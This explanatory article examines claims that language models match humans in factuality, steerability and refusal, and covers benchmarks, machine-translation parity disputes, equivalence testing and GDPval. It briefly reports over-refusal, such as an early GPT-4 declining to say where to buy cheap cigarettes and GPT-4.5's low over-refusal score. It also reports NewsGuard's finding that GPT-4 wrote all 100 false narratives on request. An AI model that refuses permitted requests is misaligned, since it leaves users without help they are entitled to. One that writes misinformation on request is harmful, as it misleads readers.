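# Claims that language models match humans in factuality, steerability and refusing unethical requests

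## What the claim says and where it comes from

Human parity is the claim that an AI model performs as well as a stated group of people on a stated measure, within a stated margin. Much of the discussion is about language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. One version of the claim is that these models now match humans in factuality (getting facts right), steerability (changing their behaviour as instructed) and refusing unethical requests.

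The three properties appear together in *GPT-4*, OpenAI's March 2023 announcement of the model. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "exhibits human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" but is less capable than people in many real-world situations. Two sentences later, it reported its "best-ever results" on factuality, on steerability and on keeping the model within its "guardrails", the limits OpenAI sets on what the model may do, but added that these results were far from perfect.

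"Human-level" compares GPT-4 with people, while "best-ever" compares it with OpenAI's own earlier models, so a best-ever result can still be below human level. The claim of parity on the three properties appears only when a reader carries "human-level" over from one sentence to the other, which is easy to do. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, put the two phrases even closer together in a launch-day post that Christian reproduces on his blog. She mentioned human-level performance on benchmarks in one sentence and "our best-ever model on factuality, steerability, and safety" in the next. Neither text gives a score for people on any of the three properties.

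The paraphrase also changes the third property by replacing guardrails, which are company policy, with "unethical", which refers to a moral standard. A company may forbid requests that many people find harmless, such as one for an erotic story, and permit others that some people find wrong. A model's refusals could therefore follow its guardrails perfectly and still not match most people's judgments of what is unethical.

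### Benchmarks, baselines and post-training

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right. MMLU, one of the benchmarks OpenAI used, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly and its predecessor GPT-3.5 answered 70.0%.

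Those two numbers rank the models but don't compare them with people. That comparison requires a human baseline, the score that people obtained on the benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for judging how close AI systems are to human level, describes how to get one by asking a large sample of people to do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for benchmark quality, gives full marks on this point only if the makers state the human score and explain how they obtained it.

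OpenAI's "human-level" claim rests on an indirect human baseline. The company gave GPT-4 exams written for people and compared its marks with the published scores of real candidates, which placed it around the top tenth for a simulated bar exam. It did not recruit people to sit the exams alongside the model. OpenAI claimed human-level performance on the majority of the exams. GPT-4 earned the top mark in AP Biology, an American exam for advanced school pupils, but scored 2 out of 5 in AP English Literature, which put it between the 8th and 22nd percentile.

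The way developers train language models gives some reason to doubt that a model with high exam scores will also be truthful, easy to steer and careful about harmful requests. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes how the finished model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's account of its safety work, describes the steps. Human trainers write examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. They also rank several of the model's outputs from best to worst, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Further training then pushes GPT-4 towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

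*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, illustrates the difference post-training makes with the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A version of Llama 3.1 405B that had only been pretrained supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida and a stray news item about an executive order, whereas a model with post-training answers the question.

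OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of its exams on GPT-4 before and after post-training, and the average score rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%, so the exam results come mostly from pretraining. Post-training made a larger difference to factuality. On TruthfulQA, a public benchmark that pairs questions with tempting false answers, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before post-training but much better afterwards. The two sentences in the announcement therefore largely describe the results of different stages of training, and a high exam score is weak evidence about factuality, steerability or refusing unethical requests. Post-training also had a drawback for truthfulness. GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right before post-training, but OpenAI found that the match was worse afterwards.

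### What OpenAI measured for each property

Factuality is how far a model's statements agree with established fact. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, for example, has made a factual error. OpenAI tested factuality with nine internal sets of questions designed to trick models, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5. OpenAI's announcement reported the gain as "40% higher", a relative figure. If both numbers describe the same average, GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%, so about a third of GPT-4's answers still failed.

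People supplied the answer key for these tests, and a perfect score would mean that every answer agreed with what OpenAI called "human ideal responses". OpenAI did not report how often an ordinary person, or an expert without reference books, would have matched the key. On TruthfulQA, it reported a score of around 60% for GPT-4 and 30% for an earlier version. It again compared GPT-4 in its charts with GPT-3.5 and with a model from Anthropic, a rival developer.

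Steerability is how accurately a model changes its behaviour as instructed, without making other changes. For example, a model asked to shorten an email should keep the meeting time the same. OpenAI published no score under that name. The announcement describes system messages, which developers use to set the model's style and task, and says these are also the easiest way to get round the model's limits. The system card mentions "enhanced steerability" but gives no measurement of it.

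The closest quantitative evidence is a preference test. OpenAI took 5,214 prompts from its users, collected one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5 for each, and asked human labelers to judge whether each answer was what the user would have wanted. The labelers, who did not know which model had written which answer, preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of the prompts. But they could prefer an answer for any of its merits, so a more knowledgeable model could win without being any easier to steer. The test also did not compare the models with humans, since the labelers only judged answers and did not write any. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page describes a more direct test, in which a program checks an answer against every constraint in the prompt and fails it if it misses any.

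Refusal means declining a request because it is unethical or harmful, such as a request to write a text message that pretends to come from someone's bank. Declining an acceptable request is a fault called over-refusal. For example, an early version of GPT-4, asked where to find cheap cigarettes, replied that its programming did not let it help people obtain illegal or harmful products. OpenAI reported that the finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it followed company policy 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. Both figures are relative to GPT-3.5 and use OpenAI's own policy as the standard.

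OpenAI also did not report testing how often people would refuse the requests given to GPT-4. More than 50 outside experts worked on the model before its release, but their job was to provoke it into bad behaviour.

Even the comparison with earlier models depended on the test. A week after GPT-4's launch, Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023) reported on an experiment by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write up 100 well-known false narratives. GPT-3.5 produced 80 of them and GPT-4 produced all 100, including propaganda about the origin of HIV that GPT-3.5 had debunked in response to the same request. One company's list of 100 prompts is a narrow sample, and it tests how often the models write falsehoods on request, not how often they make errors unprompted, but the results show that "best-ever" did not hold on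 every reasonable test.

### The parts of a complete parity claim

A reader needs six pieces of information to check a claim of human parity. The first is the model version, since developers revise models under the same name (OpenAI ran different parts of its GPT-4 exams on snapshots from different dates). The second and third are the task set and the metric. The fourth is the reference group, the people whose performance supplies the human baseline. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that what counts as "human-level" shifts with the benchmark and the sample of people. The fifth is the testing conditions, which include the instructions, tools and number of attempts given to the model and to the people. The sixth is the equivalence margin, the largest difference from the human baseline that still counts as parity, which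 the testers set before they begin.

Published guidance already recommends much of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for reporting the number of human participants, a measure of statistical uncertainty and any important differences between the human and AI tests. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which found that earlier claims about language understanding were poorly grounded, recommends publishing each person's answers so that others can recalculate the human score.

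A comparison Anthropic made before GPT-4 comes fairly close to a complete claim. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company's researchers hired writers to write exemplary conversations between a person and an assistant, removed the writers' final replies, and had their own models reply instead. Crowdworkers then ranked the replies. The table lists this alongside a headline from *Technical Performance*, a 2026 chapter from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), that describes AI capability as "surpassing human-level performance".

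| Part of the claim | Anthropic's comparison with writers | Stanford HAI's headline |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Anthropic's best helpful-and-harmless model of 2022 | "Frontier models", none named |
| Task set | Prompts from conversations that the writers composed | Humanity's Last Exam, named beneath the headline |
| Metric | Share of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the model's reply: 56% | A gain of 30 percentage points in a year |
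| Reference group | Freelance writers, chosen for past work and good reviews | Unspecified; a passing mention of human experts |
| Testing conditions | Writers saw examples and aimed for ideal conversations; the model wrote 17 replies and the median one, as ranked by another Anthropic model, went to the crowdworkers | None given |
| Margin | None; "roughly comparable" | None |

Even the better claim lacks a margin for how close to a tie counts as a match, and the conclusion depends on that margin. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful-and-harmless model to the writers 56% of the time, and a second model, trained only to be helpful, 51% of the time. If a match means being within five points of an even 50% split, the second model matches the writers and the first exceeds them, while a margin of ten points would make both a match. Sampling error would add more uncertainty. The researchers urged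 caution for other reasons: they considered many of the prompts "softball questions" and expected their models to fall well short of what a sophisticated human assistant could offer over chat. Because the prompts were soft, the comparison also provides little evidence about refusal, although Anthropic had trained the first model for harmlessness.

The Stanford headline has the same problem as the GPT-4 announcement. It reports a gain of 30 points in a year, which compares models only with last year's models. Without the experts' score, a reader cannot tell whether that gain took a model past the experts or left it far below them.

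Some comparisons between models and humans are better documented. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 leading models passed recorded expert baselines on a growing number of bounded, well-specified tasks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. On factuality, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has at least compared how often models and people make things up. For steerability and refusal, a brief web search found no later statement that explicitly claims human parity, but the search did not cover news archives or the system cards of late 2026, so such a statement may exist.

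OpenAI's later documents still compare models with other models. The 2025 *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes GPT-4.5 as "on par" with two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, in refusing unsafe content. On requests combining text and images, GPT-4.5 scored 0.99 for avoiding unsafe output, the same as GPT-4o, but 0.31 for avoiding over-refusal, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.96 for o1. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* puts incorrect claims at 4.5% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 12.7% for the earlier model o3, and gives no figure for people.

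## What counts as parity and how it is tested

Two testers can agree on the model, the tasks and the reference group and still disagree about parity, because "as good as people" has at least four meanings:

- The model and the people have equal average scores.
- A statistical test finds no significant difference between their scores.
- Judges prefer the model's work at least as often as a person's.
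- Judges cannot tell the model's work from a person's.

A model can meet one of these standards and miss another. Suppose a person scores 80 out of 100 on each of ten tasks, while a model scores 85 on eight tasks and 60 on the other two. Both average 80, but a judge who compares their work task by task will prefer the model's on eight tasks. If the model's two weak scores drop to 30, its average falls to 74, but the judge still prefers its work on eight tasks. A count of preferences doesn't show how bad the worst work is, which may matter most in medicine or law.

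If a test is small, even a large gap in averages can also fail to be statistically significant. For example, if a model answers 12 of 20 questions correctly and a person answers 15, the model is 15 percentage points behind, but that difference is not significant with so few questions.

Judges may rate a model's work as highly as a person's and still recognise it as the model's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare unlabelled work by models and human experts, but warned that graders could have recognised some models by their style. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Judges may also fail to tell two pieces of work apart when one is far worse, because they lack the knowledge to spot its faults. A reader without legal training, for instance, may be unable to tell a brief with invented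 citations from a sound one. The Turing test measures parity by whether a judge can identify the machine from conversation alone (a version with persona prompts is discussed under steerability).

Parity is also a weaker claim than superhuman performance. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, reserves "super-human" for a computer that does significantly better than people and uses "human parity" when there is no significant difference. Others use such terms more loosely. In OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model beat the foundation's human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. He describes this as effectively human-level performance. A model that does this is well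 above parity, so "human-level" here must mean "at or above the baseline". Both kinds of claim also depend on who set the baseline, which the next section discusses using SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding.

### The dispute over machine translation

Machine translation researchers were the first to define human parity formally, and the argument that followed shows that whether a system reaches parity depends heavily on the definition. In March 2018 a Microsoft team claimed parity with professional translators for news translated from Chinese into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) gave two definitions. Under the first, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human one. Under the second, it reaches parity if there is "no statistically significant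 difference" between the quality scores of its translations and those of human translations.

The team used the second definition, which is easier to meet because it requires only that a test fail to detect a difference between the translations, not that someone judge them equally good.

In each round of rating, fifteen bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The team then converted each rating to the number of standard deviations above or below the worker's own average, so that strict and lenient workers counted alike. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 on the slider and a professional translation made from scratch averaged 68.5. With at least 1,827 ratings for each, the difference was not significant.

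The same system did significantly better than two other human benchmarks: Google translations that people had corrected (67.3) and the human translation supplied with the test set (62.1). By Toral's definitions, the same machine translations were therefore at parity with one human translation and superhuman against another.

The corrected Google translations also show that the result under the second definition can depend on the amount of data. The 1,827 ratings came from three rounds on the same sentences. In the second and third rounds taken separately, with about 600 ratings per translation, the corrected translations and Microsoft's systems did not differ significantly, so they would count as equal under the second definition. In the pooled data, the corrected translations were significantly worse. Yet the best system's lead was similar, at 0.07 and 0.09 standard deviations in the two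 separate rounds and 0.10 in the pooled data.

Hassan and colleagues also ran one round on each of three other samples of sentences. In all three, the professional translation scored higher than every Microsoft system, beating the best of them by 0.01, 0.08 and 0.10 standard deviations. None of these leads was significant, but the two larger ones were about as big as the gap that became significant with three times as many ratings. It is therefore quite possible that more ratings would have made the professional translation's lead significant here too.

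The team did not claim that its system was free of errors or that the result would apply to other languages or subjects. The team's check of 500 machine-translated sentences found incorrect words in 7.6% and missing words in 5.5%.

#### Source texts and raters

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that only about half of the test set's 2,001 Chinese sentences came from articles written in Chinese. The others came from English articles that people had translated into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the researchers confirmed that the vocabulary was more varied in the half that was originally Chinese. They suspected that the simpler half had made the system look better than it was.

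To find out, they recruited two professional translators and three bilingual researchers with no translation qualifications. These raters worked through 49 documents (503 sentences) in order, seeing the neighbouring sentences as they ranked the professional, Microsoft and Google translations. The rankings were converted into TrueSkill scores, which rise when a translation is ranked above another. The table leaves out Google's system, which came last throughout.

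| Sentences and raters | Human translation | Microsoft's system | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally English, all raters | 0.772 | 1.059 | No |
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.939 | 1.199 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, professional translators | 2.247 | 1.197 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, other raters | 1.324 | 0.940 | No |

The machine was slightly ahead on sentences originally written in English and clearly behind on those originally written in Chinese. A test set that mixes the two hides part of the difference.

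The raters' skill had a similar effect. Professional translators saw a wide gap on the originally Chinese sentences, while the other raters saw no significant gap. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.254 compared with 0.130 for the others (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Inconsistent rating makes parity easier to claim under Microsoft's second definition, because raters who miss errors or guess make the two translations look more equal.

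Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's ratings. On the originally Chinese sentences, the human translation scored about 5 points higher out of 100. The gap was significant when they analysed those sentences alone (p < 0.05) but fell just short of significance when they analysed all the ratings together (p = 0.06), so this evidence is weaker than the new rankings. Microsoft's human reference translation also contained errors, such as "Take a look of", and the researchers suspected that inexperienced translators had produced it or that people had lightly corrected machine output.

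#### Isolated sentences

All of the raters in that experiment saw the surrounding text, so it could not show how much context matters. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested this in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They used only articles originally written in Chinese and only professional translators as raters. The raters compared Microsoft's translations with the human ones, either as single sentences or as whole documents, and could declare a tie.

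Raters were asked which translation better conveyed the Chinese. When they saw single sentences, they chose the machine translation 103 times and the human one 86 times, which is not a significant difference. When they saw whole documents, they chose the human translation 104 times and the machine one 74 times, which is a significant difference. Skilled raters and original source texts were therefore not enough to reveal the difference in accuracy without context.

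In one article about an app, the human translator rendered the app's name as "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation had "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places, because each sentence was translated separately. A rater who sees only one of these sentences cannot tell that the name varies.

When raters saw only the English and chose the better text, they preferred the human translation in both conditions, by 106 to 66 for sentences and by 99 to 44 for documents. Läubli and colleagues assumed that the human translation was better, and so considered the protocol that showed a larger difference between the two to be more sensitive. That is reasonable for news, which people read as whole articles. Someone who needs only single sentences translated could reasonably give more weight to the sentence-level tie on accuracy.

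#### The 2019 claims

The organisers of WMT, an annual conference that runs a translation competition, fixed some of these faults in 2019. They used only texts originally written in the source language and showed sentences in their natural order, though still one at a time. Crowd workers and machine translation researchers rated the translations. The results again appeared to show parity for German to English and English to Russian, and superhuman performance for English to German. Toral had eight translators and six other bilingual speakers repeat the comparison on about 300 sentences per direction, with the whole source document available to them.

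For English to Russian, the translators preferred the human version in 42.3% of comparisons and the machine's in 34.4%, with ties in the rest. The difference was significant, so Toral rejected the claim of parity.

For German to English, the result depended on which human translation the machine's version was compared with. Translators saw no significant difference between the machine's version and one human translation, but preferred a second human translation to the machine's in 325 of the 544 comparisons that were not ties. The competition had used the first human translation as the reference for scoring and the second as the human competitor. The machine's wording was closer to the reference than the second translation's was, which may have lowered the second translation's score. The one rater for this language pair who was not a translator preferred the machine's version to both human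 translations by a wide margin.

For English to German, translators preferred the human version 36.9% of the time and the machine's 34.9%. Toral rejected the superhuman claim but accepted parity because the difference was not statistically significant, the same criterion Microsoft had used. Translators preferred the human version in 222 of the 432 comparisons without a tie, or 51.4%. If the ratings are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 47% to 56%, so the data are compatible with exact equality but also with translators choosing the human version 56% of the time when they have a preference.

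### Equivalence and non-inferiority

An ordinary significance test assumes that the model and the people are equal, and testers reject that assumption only if the data would be very unlikely under it. Small samples, careless raters and easy items all make rejection less likely. If testers count the lack of a significant difference as parity, they are therefore more likely to report parity when the experiment is worse.

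The remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the starting assumption is that the model falls short and the data have to overturn it. Let $p_M$ be the model's true accuracy, $p_H$ the true average accuracy of the reference group, and $D = p_M - p_H$ the difference. Let $\delta$ be the equivalence margin. A non-inferiority test compares these two hypotheses:

$$H_0: D \le -\delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: D > -\delta$$

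Rejecting $H_0$ means that the model is either better than people or worse by less than the margin. An equivalence test also rules out a large advantage for the model:

$$H_0: |D| \ge \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |D| < \delta$$

Both tests are easy to read from a confidence interval for $D$. The model is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above $-\delta$, and equivalent if the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. If the whole interval lies above zero, the model is significantly better than the reference group. When the model and the people answer separate random samples of $n_M$ and $n_H$ questions, the approximate 95% interval is

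$$\hat{D} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_M(1-\hat{p}_M)}{n_M} + \frac{\hat{p}_H(1-\hat{p}_H)}{n_H}}$$

where the hats mark the values observed in the test. (Equivalence tests at the usual 5% level use a 90% interval, so a 95% interval is slightly stricter.)

Suppose a model answers 88% of questions correctly, people answer 90%, and the testers have set a margin of 3 percentage points. With 500 questions each, the standard error of the difference is 1.98 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −5.9 to +1.9. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also extends below −3, so the test does not show parity within the margin. The test was too small to decide either way, yet the same data would count as human parity under Microsoft's definition.

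With 10,000 questions each, the interval shrinks to about −2.9 to −1.1. It excludes zero, so the model is significantly worse than people. The whole interval is also within 3 points of zero, so it would be equally accurate to report that the model has reached parity within the stated margin.

With a margin of 2.5 points, the same 10,000 questions would not establish parity. A margin that sounds small can still be large relative to the human error rate. People in this example make 10 errors per 100 questions, so a 3-point margin would allow a model to make almost 13, which is almost 30% more.

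A test with a few hundred questions can rarely show that a model matches humans to within 3 percentage points. Even if both scored exactly 90%, each would need to answer about 770 questions for the 95% confidence interval on the difference to fit within that margin. Testers can often use fewer questions if they give both sides the same ones and analyse the difference on each, since questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too.

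#### Variation between people

So far the example treats 10,000 human answers as 10,000 independent pieces of information. In practice they come from a limited number of people, some of whom are better than others, and a different group would have had a different average. If people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the testers recruit $k$ people who answer equal numbers of questions, the squared standard error of the difference is roughly

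$$\frac{p_M(1-p_M)}{n_M} + \frac{p_H(1-p_H)}{n_H} + \frac{\tau^2}{k}$$

The last term does not shrink when each person answers more questions. If 20 people give 500 answers each and their accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval runs from about −4.4 to +0.4 instead of from −2.9 to −1.1, and it no longer supports either conclusion from the large test.

| Evidence from people | 95% interval for $D$ (points) | Is the model significantly worse? | Is it at parity within 3 points? |
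|---|---|---|---|
| 500 answers, ignoring variation between people | −5.9 to +1.9 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 10,000 answers, ignoring variation between people | −2.9 to −1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 answers from 20 people, counting the variation | −4.4 to +0.4 | Not shown | Not shown |

To bring the lower end back above −3, the testers would need about 390 people, who could each answer as few as 26 questions. Testing many people on a few questions each is therefore much more informative than testing a few people on many. The extra term is necessary only if the claim is about people in general or about a profession. The testers can leave it out if they claim only that the model matches these particular 20 people, which is a much narrower claim.

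### The alternative annotator test

Annotators are people who label data, for instance by marking answers as true or false. Developers now often give this work to language models, including the marking of other models' answers, so whether a model can replace a human annotator is a parity question in its own right. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, answer it with a test that has the same form as a non-inferiority test and compares the model with one person at a time. Where every annotator labels every item, it works as follows:

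1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too.

2. The tester sets one person, $h_j$, aside. For each item $x_i$, the model $f$ receives a score for its agreement with the other people. For labels that are categories, the score is the share of the other people who chose the same label as the model:

$$S(f, x_i, j) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = h_k(x_i)\}$$

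Here $m$ is the number of people, and the bracketed term is 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise. The person set aside is scored the same way.

3. On each item, the model gets a point if its score is at least as high as the person's, and the person gets a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point. The model's average over all items is $\rho_j^f$ and the person's is $\rho_j^h$.

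4. The tester compares the two averages, with an allowance of $\varepsilon$ in the model's favour:

$$H_{0j}: \rho_j^f \le \rho_j^h - \varepsilon \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_{1j}: \rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

5. The tester repeats this for every person and corrects the results for the number of tests, so that on average no more than 5% of the model's "wins" are false.

6. The winning rate $\omega$ is the share of people against whom the model wins. If $\omega$ is at least 0.5, the model passes.

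An example shows how the allowance works. Suppose that on 100 items the model ties with the person set aside 60 times, is closer to the others 18 times and is further from them 22 times. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.78 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.82. With $\bar{d}_j$ as the average of the person's points minus the model's (0.04 here) and $s_j$ as the standard deviation of those differences (0.63), the test statistic is

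$$t_j = \frac{\bar{d}_j - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $t_j$ is about −0.9 and the p-value is about 0.17, so the model does not beat this person. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, $t_j$ is about −2.5 and the p-value is about 0.007, so the model beats this person, provided the result is still significant after the correction in step 5.

Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because replacing an expert saves more money. That makes sense for deciding whom to hire, but it is awkward as a test of parity. The model gets the largest allowance against the most capable people, and the labels in the example could beat an expert but not a crowd worker.

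The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some way of prompting it. Those models are now old, so the pass rates are out of date, but the results varied by task, which matters for any claim of general parity. On images of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

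The test measures agreement with other people, which may differ from accuracy. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal annotator under their method always gives the majority's answer. A model would therefore score better by repeating a popular misconception than by correcting it. An independent answer key is a better standard for factuality, and one is often available.

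A later method, *AltRA-Test* (2026), relaxes the requirement that the same people label all the items. It repeatedly draws items and several human labels for each, then replaces one of the human labels with the model's. The model passes if agreement within the mixed panels is non-inferior to agreement within the all-human panels. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

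### GDPval and the effect of ties

Ties complicate any comparison by preference, and GDPval is a prominent example. Its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet, come from 44 occupations and take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published results on 220 of them. Professionals from the relevant occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three graders compared each attempt with the expert's work.

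The headline measure was the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rated the model's work as better than the expert's or as good. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's model at the time, came first with 47.6%, and the researchers concluded that the best models were approaching experts in quality. (The paper's next sentence puts wins and ties at "just over half the tasks", which does not fit the 47.6%.)

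It is tempting to read 50% on this measure as the point of parity, but that is right only if there are no ties. Let $w$, $t$ and $l$ be the shares of comparisons that the model wins, ties and loses. Graders have no overall preference when $w = l$, and the win-or-tie rate is then

$$w + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

Every tie counts for both sides, so if graders declare a tie in a fifth of comparisons, an evenly matched model and expert each score 60%. A model that scores 50% with that share of ties has won 30% of comparisons and lost 50%. The table applies this calculation to Claude Opus 4.1's result with three hypothetical shares of ties.

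| Share of ties (hypothetical) | Claude wins | Expert wins | Win-or-tie rate that would mean parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 55% |
| 20% | 27.6% | 52.4% | 60% |

The same 47.6% could mean a near match or a model that lost almost twice as often as it won, depending on the number of ties. A system can even win or tie more than half of its comparisons and still lose more often than it wins. In Toral's English-to-Russian results, the machine won 34.4% of the translators' comparisons and tied 23.3%, so its win-or-tie rate was 57.7%. The human translation's rate was 65.6%, and the translators significantly preferred it. The alternative annotator test's average score for a model also counts ties in the model's favour. On 77% of items in one dataset, GPT-4o was at least as close to the consensus as the person set aside, but it beat none of the three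 experts in the test itself, where ties cancel out.

Reporting the shares of wins, ties and losses would fix this, as would counting each tie as half a win so that 50% always means an even match. Using each term for only one measure would also help. The appendix to *GDPval* defines "win rate" as the share of comparisons in which the model's work was better, and gives GPT-5's as 39.0%. CoinGeek, a news site, reported that GPT-5 won or drew in 38.8% of tasks. The figures are so close that either ties were very rare or one of the labels is probably wrong.

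The 47.6% figure is also less certain than it would be if all 1,980 comparisons, nine on each of 220 tasks, were independent. Comparisons on the same task share the same request and the same expert's work. The 95% interval is therefore somewhere between about 2 points either way, which assumes full independence, and nearly 7 points, which assumes that each task in effect counts only once. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. When other professionals reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost, 23% of their ratings put it ahead of the expert's.

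The second look also measured how bad GPT-5's losing work was, which a preference count leaves out. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category that covered errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The appendix gives no matching figures for experts' work that lost to a model, so these ratings can't show whether GPT-5's worst work was worse than the experts' worst.

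GDPval offers some indirect evidence about steerability. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions fully, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting.

Those results describe models from 2025, and some more recent scores take a different form. The *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the same 220 tasks but converts blind comparisons into Elo ratings, as in chess. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with a rating of 1890. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task at its highest effort setting, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which measures efficiency rather than quality.

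Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing. A rating of 1890 therefore cannot show whether a model has reached the experts' level unless the experts' work is rated in the same pool.

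## Which humans the model is compared with

Even on the same test, how a model compares with humans depends on which humans take it. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, has two human baselines. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reported that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, and estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, about 52 points above the Mechanical Turk workers and 3 points below the estimate for experts.

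Both baselines have problems. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and 34.5% is what people would score if they knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest. The expert figure is an untested estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score where exam boards published scores (around 87% for the American medical licensing exams) and made "an educated guess" elsewhere. The result describes an imaginary person who would score near the top in medicine, law, physics and dozens of other subjects.

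Language models passed the lower human baseline in 2020, when the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%. But in each of the 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored below the level the researchers expected of experts.

### The question each group answers

A claim of parity can use at least six kinds of reference group, and each answers a different question.

| Reference group | Does the model do as well as... | Main difficulty |
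|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | people hired online for small tasks? | Low pay and inattention can lower their scores |
| General population | a typical adult? | Testers need a representative sample, and most people lack specialist knowledge |
| Trained novices | someone who has had brief training in the task? | Scores depend on the training and on how many people the testers reject |
| Domain experts | a qualified professional? | Experts are expensive, and may know little outside their own specialty |
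| Best individual | the most successful person tested? | The top score rises with the number of people and includes luck |
| Panel with a majority vote | a team that pools its answers? | Voting cannot correct mistakes that most members share |

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared the same models with several of these groups. 73 people and more than 40 combinations of model and prompt labelled whether "they" in Reddit comments meant several people, anyone of a certain kind (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one particular person. Each person labelled 48 comments. The best model, Kimi K3 with a web search tool, labelled 94.5% of its comments correctly.

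| Reference group in Hartmann's study | Accuracy | Kimi K3's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual | 95.7% | −1.2 |
| Majority vote of students and self-described experts | 86.2% | 8.3 |
| Local linguistics students | 80.8% | 13.7 |
| Annotators selected for accuracy | 78.5% | 16.0 |
| Crowdworkers | about 69% | about 26 |

Kimi K3 was slightly behind the best person and far ahead of every other group, so people could cite this study either for or against the claim that the model is superhuman.

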